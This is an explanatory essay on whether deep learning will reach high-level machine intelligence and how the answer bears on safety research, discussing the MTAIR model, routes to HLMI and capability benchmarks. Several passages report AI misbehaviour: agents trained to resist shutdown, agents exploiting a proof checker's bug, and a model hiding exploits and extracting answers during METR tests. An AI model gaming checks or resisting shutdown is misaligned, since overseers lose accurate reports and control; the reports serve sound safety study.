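# Will current deep learning produce high-level machine intelligence, and which safety research depends on the answer?

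## The question and the model that posed it

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do nearly all the mental work people are now paid to do. Today's leading AI systems come from deep learning, the practice of training very large neural networks on data. One way to reach HLMI is to continue developing these systems with bigger networks, more data and ordinary improvements. Other routes are possible in theory, such as scanning a human brain and running it as software, or combining neural networks with hand-built logic.

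Many researchers who try to make advanced AI safe have a particular kind of machine in mind, so the value of their work depends on which route leads to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A method for reading the internals of a neural network may be very useful if HLMI is a neural network, but of little use otherwise. The route may also affect whether few or many projects have the technology. Both points appear in the work of Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a project to map the debate about catastrophic AI risk in one large diagram. Its members stated plainly that the value of safety research depends on the route, but mostly left this out of the diagram, which is awkward for anyone who has to choose or fund safety research now.

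### Two meanings of HLMI

MTAIR defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can, singly or together, perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or learn them quickly by human standards. A set of specialised programs could therefore qualify even if none of them were generally intelligent. The definition excludes manual work but is still demanding, because it includes the information processing done by managers, scientists and startup founders, whose jobs require social skill and coping with messy situations. The project's members preferred this term to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "transformative AI" because people often read contested assumptions about intelligence into those.

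Expert surveys use the term HLMI for something stricter. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and defined HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. A machine that could do all the world's office work, but at twice the human wage, would count as HLMI under MTAIR's definition but not the survey's. By these definitions, MTAIR's HLMI should arrive no later than the survey's, and possibly much earlier.

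It is hard to say how much earlier, because the survey answers vary widely with the phrasing of the question. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the 50% date was 2116. The two dates are about seventy years apart, although it is hard to see which occupation would be left if machines could do every task. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. They suspect a framing effect, though they note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that respondents answered the occupations question after thinking about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Even within the HLMI question, the 50% point was 17 years away for respondents who named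 a year for a given probability and 34 years away for those who named a probability for a given year. A survey date for "HLMI" is therefore weak evidence about when MTAIR's HLMI will arrive, and it is no evidence about the route.

### What deep learning is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input, such as a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a grid of parameters, applies a simple non-linear function (often replacing every negative number with zero), and passes the result to the next layer. "Deep" means the network has many layers. Large models have billions of parameters or more.

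At the start the parameters are random and the output is noise. Training fixes this by small corrections. Engineers choose a loss function L, a formula that gives a high number when the output is bad and a low number when it is good. Calculus then yields the gradient of L, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

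θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the parameters and η is the step size. The computer repeats this step an enormous number of times. The search is local because each step uses only the slope at the current parameters. MTAIR identifies the current deep learning route by these same features: large deep networks, a largely blank starting state, and local search such as gradient descent.

The first long stage of training a language model is pretraining. The network processes a vast body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or a list of facts, but the network learns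 them to the extent that they help with prediction.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as answering a question or repairing a program, and a human rater, another model or an automatic check, such as running the program's tests, scores each attempt. Training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Engineers choose a model's architecture, its training data and the loss function that scores it, but its behaviour depends on billions of parameters that no one set by hand. Much safety research responds to this by changing the loss function or by trying to work out what the parameters do. The first approach needs a system trained with a loss function, and the second needs parameters that researchers can inspect. An emulated brain would have no loss function chosen by engineers, so the first approach would not apply to it.

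### Safety agendas

A safety agenda is a research programme with a stated explanation of how its success would make advanced AI safer. For example, the internals of neural networks are a topic, and research on them becomes an agenda, or the beginning of one, when the plan is to find signs of deception inside a network before release so that the developers can retrain it.

Such accounts often assume one method of building AI, and the assumption gets little notice. *AI paradigms and AI safety* uses the example of interruptibility, which is whether operators can stop a system partway through what it is doing. Researchers may analyse this problem under the paradigm of reinforcement learning. An agent that earns reward by finishing tasks earns none while it is switched off, so training can teach it to stop people from switching it off. Operators of an emulated brain would also want to be able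 to stop it, but researchers would have to rebuild the argument about reward from scratch.

### From Cottier and Shah's map to MTAIR

MTAIR started from a diagram in Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (August 2019). The diagram put the field's disputed questions in boxes and joined them with arrows, which Cottier and Shah described as "flows of evidence or soft relations" rather than strict implications. They deliberately left out a lot, including premises that most safety researchers already accepted.

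One box in the model is labelled "ML scales to AGI?" It stands for the question of whether present machine learning (ML) techniques, including deep learning, can reach general human-level ability without fundamental changes in assumptions or methods. Cottier and Shah wrote that the relevance of current ML safety work to the highest-stakes problems seems to depend strongly on the answer. They reported that people who do this work admit much of it could turn out to be irrelevant, but defend it as a chance worth taking. They also gave two separate reasons for doing foundational research instead. A researcher might doubt that ML will scale, or might expect it to scale well but think that a satisfactory solution to alignment (getting AI to do, or try to do, what its overseers intend) still needs deep new insight. Someone who firmly believes that deep learning will scale could therefore still choose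 either agenda.

In August 2021 MTAIR's members began publishing a much larger version as a sequence of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, which they called preliminary. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in June 2022. The team planned first to map the hypotheses and disagreements, based on a literature review and talks with experts. Experts would then supply probabilities for the individual boxes in the map, and a computer would repeatedly draw random values from them (a Monte Carlo simulation) to estimate, for example, the chance of a particular catastrophe or the chance that a particular safety approach prevents it.

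An arrow from A to B in MTAIR's diagram means that information about A should change one's estimate of B, whether or not A causes B. The inputs are modules, or bundles of related boxes, on hardware, neuroscience, AI progress, races between developers and general beliefs about intelligence. These feed into boxes on how HLMI might arrive and how fast it might improve, which feed into the failure scenarios. In one chain, whether HLMI acts as an agent with goals affects whether it would try to modify itself or design successors, which affects how suddenly its abilities could grow, which affects the chance of catastrophe. Safety agendas feed in from their own modules.

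The project wanted its module on AI progress to estimate when HLMI would arrive and what kind it would be. The date limits how long safety researchers have. According to the project, the kind affects both which safety agendas probably have to succeed for humanity to avoid the failure scenarios and how likely HLMI is to be distributed over many systems and owners rather than concentrated in a few.

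### Where the model stops short

MTAIR forecasts HLMI by three methods. The first sets separate hardware and software requirements for each of seven possible routes, from current deep learning to a catch-all for the unforeseen, and uses the date when the first one succeeds. The second looks at how often comparably ambitious projects, such as harnessing nuclear energy or curing cancer, have succeeded, and at how often civilisation has gone through something like the Industrial Revolution. The third extends present trends in automation and in the subfields of AI.

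Only the route-by-route method predicts which kind of HLMI will be built. A base rate for ambitious science projects, for example, gives a year but no information about how the machine works. When a simulation run selects one of the other two methods, the later modules that depend on the route lack this information. The project's members knew this and asked readers for suggestions.

The connection to safety agendas is thinner still. MTAIR's members described this part of their work as much less finished than the rest, and put some of the blame on the agendas, many of which had no clear published account of how they were supposed to help. They proposed four questions for any agenda:

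1. What does success look like, which parts of the alignment problem does it address, and how does it reduce risk?
2. What does the agenda assume about how AI will progress, and how far does it rely on one paradigm?
3. How long will the work take, and how much does that depend on more money or support?
4. What happens if the work succeeds only partly, including effects on other agendas and on AI capabilities?

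The second question is about the route to high-level machine intelligence. The MTAIR team wrote an imaginary agenda as a template for others, with a place to list the machine-learning trends it relies on. But putting a question to researchers does not make it part of a model, and the agendas that MTAIR did work through show the difference.

The most detailed is iterated distillation and amplification. In this scheme, a person works with several copies of an AI on questions too hard for the person alone, developers train a new AI to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats. In MTAIR, the scheme is a workable answer to its part of the alignment problem if three conditions all hold. The research must finish before unaligned HLMI arrives. The resulting system must compete with rivals on training cost, running cost and ability. And any system that performs perfectly on the training objective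 must at least be trying to do what its overseer wants. The boxes underneath cover investment, luck, extra time from a late warning, and the date of HLMI. None represents the route to HLMI, even though the scheme assumes a machine that developers can cheaply and repeatedly train to imitate, which fits a neural network much better than a scanned brain.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's work on highly reliable agent designs, a mathematical attempt to understand how a trustworthy agent would reason, has a simpler diagram. Its boxes cover whether the research is possible, how difficult it is and whether it can finish in time, but again not the route to HLMI. Transparency research, which tries to make the workings of AI systems intelligible, has no diagram of its own, only some boxes in another module about detecting or avoiding deception. This is where the project came closest to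 accounting for the route. Its written list of disagreements includes the worry that today's tools will not suit the kind of system HLMI turns out to be, with the example that findings about vision networks may not transfer to language networks. Both use deep learning, and if transfer between them is doubtful, transfer between different routes is more doubtful. The project had not yet found a way to build this into its model.

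So in these diagrams the route can reach an agenda only through the calendar. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2045. The diagram for iterated distillation and amplification gives the same chance of success whether the machine is a trained network or an emulated brain, unless the user quietly adjusts the other inputs by hand. What a funder needs is a sum over routes:

value of an agenda = Σ (probability of route r) × (value of the agenda if r happens)

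Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that high-level machine intelligence will come from deep learning, and that a safety agenda has a 50% chance of working if it does and a 10% chance if it comes by another route. The agenda's overall chance of working is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. Someone who pictures a neural network while filling in the diagram will enter 50% instead, and nothing in the diagram will alert them to the mistake.

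Later quantitative work inside the project did not fix this. Some of its members built an interactive calculator based on Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI. It multiplies estimates for a series of propositions that starts with capable planning systems being feasible and people having strong incentives to build them, and ends with catastrophe. None of the propositions concerns how people build the system. A modeller cannot simply add one that does and look up the numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of their key parameters as contested.

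The older map also does not fully connect the route to HLMI with who owns it. A reader commenting on Cottier and Shah's post in October 2021 noticed that no arrow ran from "ML scales to AGI" to "Many powerful AIs", and thought one obviously should. MTAIR gives the distribution of HLMI a separate module, but two of the three forecasting methods omit the route, so it cannot reliably inform that module.

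A person deciding which safety research to do or fund therefore has to supply most of the chain herself. She has to distinguish the routes to HLMI clearly enough that evidence can favor one over another, weigh the evidence on whether current methods will get there, and assign rough probabilities. Then she can ask what each research agenda assumes about the machine, and how much of the agenda's value would remain if someone built the machine differently. She also needs a view on how the route affects who holds advanced AI, since safety work meant for a handful of careful laboratories may be of little use in a world with thousands of developers. She needs all of this to divide money and people among the agendas, and she will have to divide them before anyone knows which route leads to HLMI.

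## Telling current deep learning apart from other routes

A funder can assign a probability to each of the seven routes that MTAIR lists. The table shows what the project's members thought each route would need.

| Route | Hardware | Software and data |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | The computation evolution used, adjusted for luck and for engineers' shortcuts | An environment or dataset that selects for general intelligence |
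| Current deep learning plus ordinary advances | A weighted mix of five estimates, reduced by algorithmic progress | Enough training data of the right kind |
| Statistical-symbolic hybrids | The deep learning figure, scaled up or down | Data plus deliberately designed symbolic methods |
| Cognitive-science approach | The computation in a human upbringing | An understanding of how the mind learns |
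| Whole brain emulation or simulation | At least the brain's own computation, and more if fine detail matters | Brain scanning, detailed neuroscience, a model of the body, and legal and social acceptance |
| Neuromorphic AI | The computation in a human upbringing | Neuroscience of the brain's low-level processes |
| Other methods | Unknown | Unknown |

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate systems, discards those that score badly and makes altered copies of the rest. MTAIR puts present-day algorithms of this kind on the same route as a full simulation of animal evolution, and estimates the hardware from what evolution itself used:

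computation = (activity of all nervous systems + simulation of their surroundings) × luck ÷ speed-up

The count covers evolution from the first neurons to humans. The luck term allows for the possibility that intelligence rarely evolves even on planets like Earth, so that most reruns of evolution would fail. The speed-up is included because engineers could choose the population size, select more strongly for intelligence and replace an animal's whole life with a short test. They would still need an environment that rewards general intelligence, and few environments do, according to what MTAIR calls the hard paths hypothesis. The hypothesis also applies to deep learning, where suitable training data may be hard to find.

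For deep learning, MTAIR combines five estimates of the computation needed for training, which it calls anchors. The first is the evolutionary figure, adjusted for whether today's training methods search better or worse than evolution did. The second is the computation in a human upbringing, found by multiplying 86 billion neurons by the computation each performs in a year, by 18 years, and by a factor for what evolution had already built into the newborn. The third and fourth estimate the training needed for a network of a particular size, based on the length of the human genome in one case and the computation in a brain in the other. The fifth extends the trend in benchmark scores.

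The three routes based on the brain copy it at different levels. Whole brain emulation reproduces the structure and dynamics of an entire brain. The emulation has to behave like a human, but it need not predict what the scanned person would have done, just as a weather simulation can be realistic without predicting the weather on a particular day. The cognitive-science approach copies high-level processes, so the machine might have a part that does the job of a brain region without containing anything like a neuron. Neuromorphic AI uses realistic neurons or similar low-level parts but arranges them differently from a human brain.

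Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, objected to calling one route to HLMI "cognitive science". He pointed out that a short program can train a far more complicated image classifier. If an adult mind is also mostly a trained model, someone building HLMI needs the brain's learning algorithm and can ignore most of what cognitive scientists study. A better name for this route is "brain-like AGI", meaning AI that uses the human brain's learning algorithms without copying any particular brain.

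MTAIR bases its estimate for "other methods" on the history of AI. Researchers came up with about six routes in the 65 years from 1956 to 2021, which gives roughly a 9% chance of a new one each year. Merging evolutionary algorithms with deep learning would reduce the count to five and the chance to 8%. The difference is small, but even this catch-all estimate depends on what counts as a separate route.

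### Three tests of a distinct route

Asking experts where the boundaries between routes lie has not worked well. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) describes a 2009 workshop at which 13 specialists tried to agree on a roadmap to human-level AI. The specialists tended to recommend roadmaps that matched their own research, and the organisers compared the task to a mountain with many paths, the easiest of which was hard to identify.

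MTAIR did not use a single principle either. It separates evolutionary algorithms from deep learning because they search differently, but it groups today's evolutionary algorithms with simulated evolution largely because one hardware estimate serves both. It also expects the cognitive-science approach to use deep learning. Three separate questions are more useful than the labels:

- **Learning test:** does the machine acquire its abilities by a different procedure?
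- **Resource test:** does it need different hardware, data or supporting technology?
- **Safety test:** would it go wrong in different ways, or need different tools to keep it safe?

The learning test is the main one used to define the current deep learning route, since the definition specifies large networks, a blank start and local search. The resource test is more useful for predicting when a route will succeed and who can afford it. The safety test matters most for choosing a research agenda, and its result can differ from those of the other two.

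Neuromorphic AI and whole brain emulation are similar under the resource test, but Eth (2017) judged their safety very differently. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* found that both depend on neuroscience and computer hardware, although Eth thought emulation would also need nanoscale probes to study the brain at work. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he argued that a neuromorphic system would be messy, hard to align and without human compassion, while an emulated person would bring human values along. He cautioned, however, that an economy that copied emulations for profit would select for productive workers and might not select for ethical ones.

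Evolutionary algorithms and deep learning show the reverse pattern. Their learning procedures differ and, based on MTAIR's figures, their hardware requirements may differ widely too. But engineers who evolved a large neural network would face a familiar safety problem, because they would have selected it for its score without knowing what goals, if any, it had acquired. Methods for inspecting a network's parameters might work on it almost unchanged.

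Some proposals fall between routes. A reader of MTAIR's work described "brain imitation learning", in which researchers record human brain activity with electrodes and use ordinary deep learning to train a network to predict the recordings, hoping that it learns some of the brain's algorithms. MTAIR replied that its model handles approaches between two methods badly.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers typically train a model to do this through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, the training stages after pretraining, which often use such tasks, began to match and overtake pretraining in compute over the previous year.

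By the learning test, training a model on scores for its own attempts is still current deep learning. It updates the same network with the same kind of gradient steps, and only the source of the signal has changed, from human text to those scores. Resource needs change somewhat more than the learning method does. Good human text may run out later this decade, whereas developers with enough computing power can generate more tasks and simulations.

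Systems on the same route can pose different safety problems. Training that rewards results also rewards any behaviour that scores well without achieving the intended result. Genewein and colleagues report a recurring pattern in which groups of AI agents, given a goal, an automatic evaluator and plenty of computation, start to coordinate and explore alternatives when the standard approaches fail. Some of what the agents find falls in areas the evaluator barely checks. A safety agenda designed for a model that only predicts text may therefore need revision for a reasoning model.

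The DeepMind report divides the field into "evolutions" of the current paradigm and "paradigm shifts". Reinforcement learning after pretraining belongs to the current paradigm, while pretraining by reinforcement learning might be a shift. MTAIR's definition would include both. A weakness of DeepMind's distinction is that a topic counts as an evolution when a large research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models, so a method could change category by becoming popular. The distinction still matters for safety, because a network that learned everything by trial and error might never acquire human language, and its overseers would then have no written reasoning to read.

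### Systems with a proof checker

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving mathematical statements, looks more like a hybrid. It combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess and Go (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. A separate model translated about a million mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs or disproofs, and the language model was trained on each one that passed the check.

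AlphaProof can also train on a single hard problem by generating millions of variants and learning from them before it tries the original again (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*). At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. A companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People had first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

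AlphaProof is deep learning by the learning test, because all the improvement happens in a neural network. Lean checks the proofs unusually strictly but does not learn. AlphaProof's resource needs are more distinctive, because people have written few formal proofs and the developers had to create training problems themselves.

The safety implications depend on how developers use the proof checker, Lean. If they use it only to score attempts in training and then release the model without it, the result is another reasoning model. If the system outputs only what Lean has approved, users can trust a proof without trusting the network that wrote it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) even claims that this completely eliminates hallucinations.

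That is too strong as a claim about a whole system, because a valid proof of a badly translated statement proves the wrong thing, and the software around a proof can have bugs. In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, summarised by Genewein and colleagues, agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. More broadly, HLMI has to do the work of managers and founders, and no formal checker exists for decisions such as whom to hire.

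### "Symbolic" and the bitter lesson

Google DeepMind calls AlphaGeometry 2 a "neuro-symbolic hybrid" because it pairs a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry. In MTAIR, such hybrids would be less likely to reach HLMI the more one accepts the argument of Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). The essay argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to plan as if the available computing power were fixed, so they build in human knowledge to get better results soon. Then computation becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake theirs.

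Byrnes thought MTAIR was applying the bitter lesson to the wrong target. He wrote that a symbolic system need not be hand-crafted, though people often treat "symbolic" as the opposite of brute force. He imagined an algorithm that takes in a vast amount of unstructured data and builds the giant probabilistic graphical model (a network of discrete variables with probabilistic links between them) that best explains it. The algorithm would be symbolic, statistical and fully compatible with the bitter lesson. Byrnes added that this was close to his own simplified picture of the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer. He accepted that symbolic methods and hand-built structure often go together in current practice.

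Eth, by then working on MTAIR, agreed and went further, suggesting that even a system with many hand-crafted parts might be consistent with Sutton's lesson. He read Sutton as claiming that, among methods that are already competitive, the one that makes better use of computation will usually pull ahead as computation grows. The crudest method won't necessarily win, because it may never become competitive. Engineers might also build in general biases that scale well, which is different from writing down facts about a subject. Eth wondered how much of the lesson would still hold if growth in computing power levelled off, since the larger gains might then come from elsewhere.

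The DeepMind report supports his reading. Genewein and colleagues note that giving brute-force search more computation fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. The breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, for example by using learned estimates of which positions were promising. Their point and Eth's both suggest that MTAIR's penalty should apply to hand-written knowledge of a subject, not to symbols as such. Lean would largely avoid the penalty, because its rules are general logic and more computation allows more search within them, but a geometry engine would be more exposed to it.

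Byrnes's example also matters for safety. One attraction of hybrids is that people can read the symbolic part, mostly because people wrote it. But a graphical model with a billion learned variables might be as hard to understand as a neural network.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve puts a language model inside an evolutionary search, so it spans two of MTAIR's routes. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which the system keeps a population of programs and the language model "mutates" some of the better ones by rewriting parts of their code. The evaluator acts as the fitness function. In the version that *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, only correct, top-ranked programs return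 to the database, and the ranking also preserves some variety so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.

AlphaEvolve's outer loop is an evolutionary algorithm. It improves programs rather than the parameters of a network, and it uses no gradient. Under a strict reading of the learning test, AlphaEvolve would therefore belong to the evolutionary route.

The resource test gives a different result. MTAIR's estimate for evolution covers hundreds of millions of years of animal brains, mostly because natural selection works on random variation. AlphaEvolve starts with a language model that can already program and propose sensible changes. Its costs come from running that model and an evaluator, so progress in deep learning makes it better and cheaper almost automatically.

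AlphaEvolve produces programs in ordinary code, which are safer to inspect than a network. The difficulty is in specifying the evaluator that scores them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system, found that subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. They often learned what they had failed to specify only when they saw early results. Developers who train reasoning models by reinforcement learning have the same problem. For a funder, AlphaEvolve belongs with current deep learning, because its general ability comes from the language model and reasoning models need most of the same safety work. The classification would change if the evolved program were itself a new way of building AI.

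### World models and continual learning

A world model predicts how a situation will develop, often so that an agent can compare possible actions before acting. Genewein and colleagues discuss better internal world models as an evolution of today's systems, but they list a move to explicit world models among the possible paradigm shifts.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, favours joint-embedding models. In these models, one network, the encoder, turns part of a video into a list of numbers that summarises it. A second network uses the list for a visible part to predict the list for a hidden part. The loss measures how far the prediction is from the encoder's output for the hidden part, so the system does not have to predict every pixel. Developers also have to stop the encoder from giving every video the same list, because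 that list would be perfectly predictable but contain no information about the video.

Under MTAIR's definition, this would count as current deep learning, since only the prediction task is new. The main resource shifts from text to video and interaction. But a planner that uses such a model could have quite different safety problems. It would choose the action whose predicted result its cost function rates lowest, and engineers might be able to examine that function separately. Safety proposals for world models build on this feature. However, the planner would not produce the written reasoning that a language model does, which is a concern for anyone who relies on monitoring that reasoning.

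Developers now usually freeze a model's parameters before release. With continual learning, a model would keep updating them as it works. It would use the same gradient steps as before, so it counts as ordinary deep learning under the learning test, and Genewein and colleagues classify continual learning as an evolution. A known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the network learned earlier. AlphaProof's training on a single problem is a narrow form of learning after release, limited to a domain where a program can check each result.

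Some researchers use "continual learning" more loosely, to include a frozen model that saves notes and retrieves them later. The network in use is then still the one the developers tested, though its behaviour also depends on a growing file of notes that someone could inspect. If the model's parameters change after release, the developers' tests apply to a network that no longer exists, and separate copies could each change differently. A safety agenda that consists of testing a model once before release would therefore be partly useful for a model that only saves notes, but almost useless for one whose parameters keep changing.

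### When deep learning invents its successor

Current deep learning might never reach HLMI but still become good enough at AI research to discover a method that does. Genewein and colleagues list the failure of the neural network paradigm as a potential bottleneck, but respond that even systems short of human-level AI might speed up the search for a replacement. Today's models already help with AI research by making programming faster, and AlphaEvolve has used a language model to find new algorithms. They see evaluation as the main practical obstacle here too, because an automated search for better AI needs a fast and reliable way to recognise improvements, and nobody has one for general intelligence.

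MTAIR models only part of this. Early AI can speed up algorithmic progress on the deep learning route, but the estimate for other routes relies on the historical rate of about one new method every eleven years. That rate would be a poor guide if AI systems took over much of the research.

A deep learning system might design a different kind of machine to replace it. If the system is already HLMI when it does this, then current deep learning produced HLMI, and the replacement came later. If it isn't, and the replacement is the first HLMI, the case should count as a different route that shares a history with deep learning. Either way, safety researchers would have two kinds of machine to deal with, even though investors and companies might see one continuous programme.

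Whether a method invented by deep learning counts as deep learning affects the sum over routes. The safety agenda in the earlier example had a 50% chance of working under deep learning and a 10% chance otherwise. Suppose this time that there is a 50% chance that deep learning produces high-level machine intelligence itself, a 20% chance that it falls short but invents the method that succeeds, and a 30% chance that people find another route without it. The agenda's overall chance of working is then 38% if the invented method counts as deep learning and 30% if it counts as another route.

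This case needs its own line in the calculation because the agenda might protect one stage but not the other. It might prevent the inventing system from sabotaging its research or hiding a flaw in the successor's design, yet still be useless on the successor itself. If its chance of working in this case is 30%, the total is 34%, though these numbers are made up.

Eth considered a similar sequence in 2017, with emulated people in place of neural networks. Bostrom had argued that building emulations first would put humanity through two dangerous transitions, because more powerful AI written from scratch would still follow. Eth replied that the second transition would be riskier, and that careful, fast-thinking emulations might handle it better than biological humans. His case depends on the emulations having human values from the start. Researchers would have no such assurance about a deep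 learning system, so much more would depend on whether they had made it trustworthy before letting it choose its successor's design.

The change might also be too gradual to date. Automated researchers could alter the network's architecture one month and its training procedure the next, with each change small enough to pass as an ordinary improvement. Eventually the machine could fail every test for being current deep learning without anyone announcing a new paradigm, so developers would have to keep checking whether their safety tools still worked on it.

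## Testing whether current methods can get there

The current deep learning route includes bigger networks, more data and ordinary improvements, but no fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Nobody can prove in advance that this will be enough to reach HLMI, so researchers can only look for results that would be likely if it were enough and unlikely if it weren't.

Many famous results fail this standard. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods can reach HLMI. She thinks AI had a 90% chance of mastering some mathematics benchmark by now if they can, and a 60% chance if they will stall before that, since a system could be superb at mathematics and still be unable to run a company. When a model masters the benchmark, she should raise her estimate only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%.

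If an ability that HLMI requires barely improved as resources grew, that would be a clearer sign that something new is needed. Resources are growing fast enough to make this a serious test. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar rises about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware rises 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together these raise "effective compute" about elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold. At that rate, an ability that stayed flat for three years would have failed to improve despite a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

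The best sign that current methods are enough would be steady improvement on long, messy work that no program can grade. Developers can't easily train on such work directly, and it is a large part of what managers, scientists and founders do.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, created the best-known measure of AI progress. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

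METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. Each agent attempts more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, six times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks.

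In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative.

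However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite has few very long tasks, and for many of those its staff had to guess how long a person would take. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

Cheating has also made the measure less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored its cheating attempts.

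Even a perfect measurement would cover a narrow kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so they resemble work a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was graded by automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons.

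METR changed its tests in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work like this best separates the two hypotheses, though one round of results can't show whether the models are improving at it.

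### A combined index and a mathematics exam

Single benchmarks soon become too easy to distinguish between new models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks. It gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. These values are fitted so that the predicted score, 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), matches the known scores as closely as possible. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared on one scale, provided other models' scores link the tests.

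Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship, lists the model at 167 points, up from 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam notes that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. If that relation held, a 17-point gain would be more than three doublings. An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

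Reasoning models are still current deep learning, so the acceleration came from an ordinary improvement to existing methods. This counts against any 2023 prediction that language models would level off without a new paradigm.

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that the best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98%. The two scores come from different editions, because Epoch corrected many faulty problems in between, but the corrections could not account for most of the gain.

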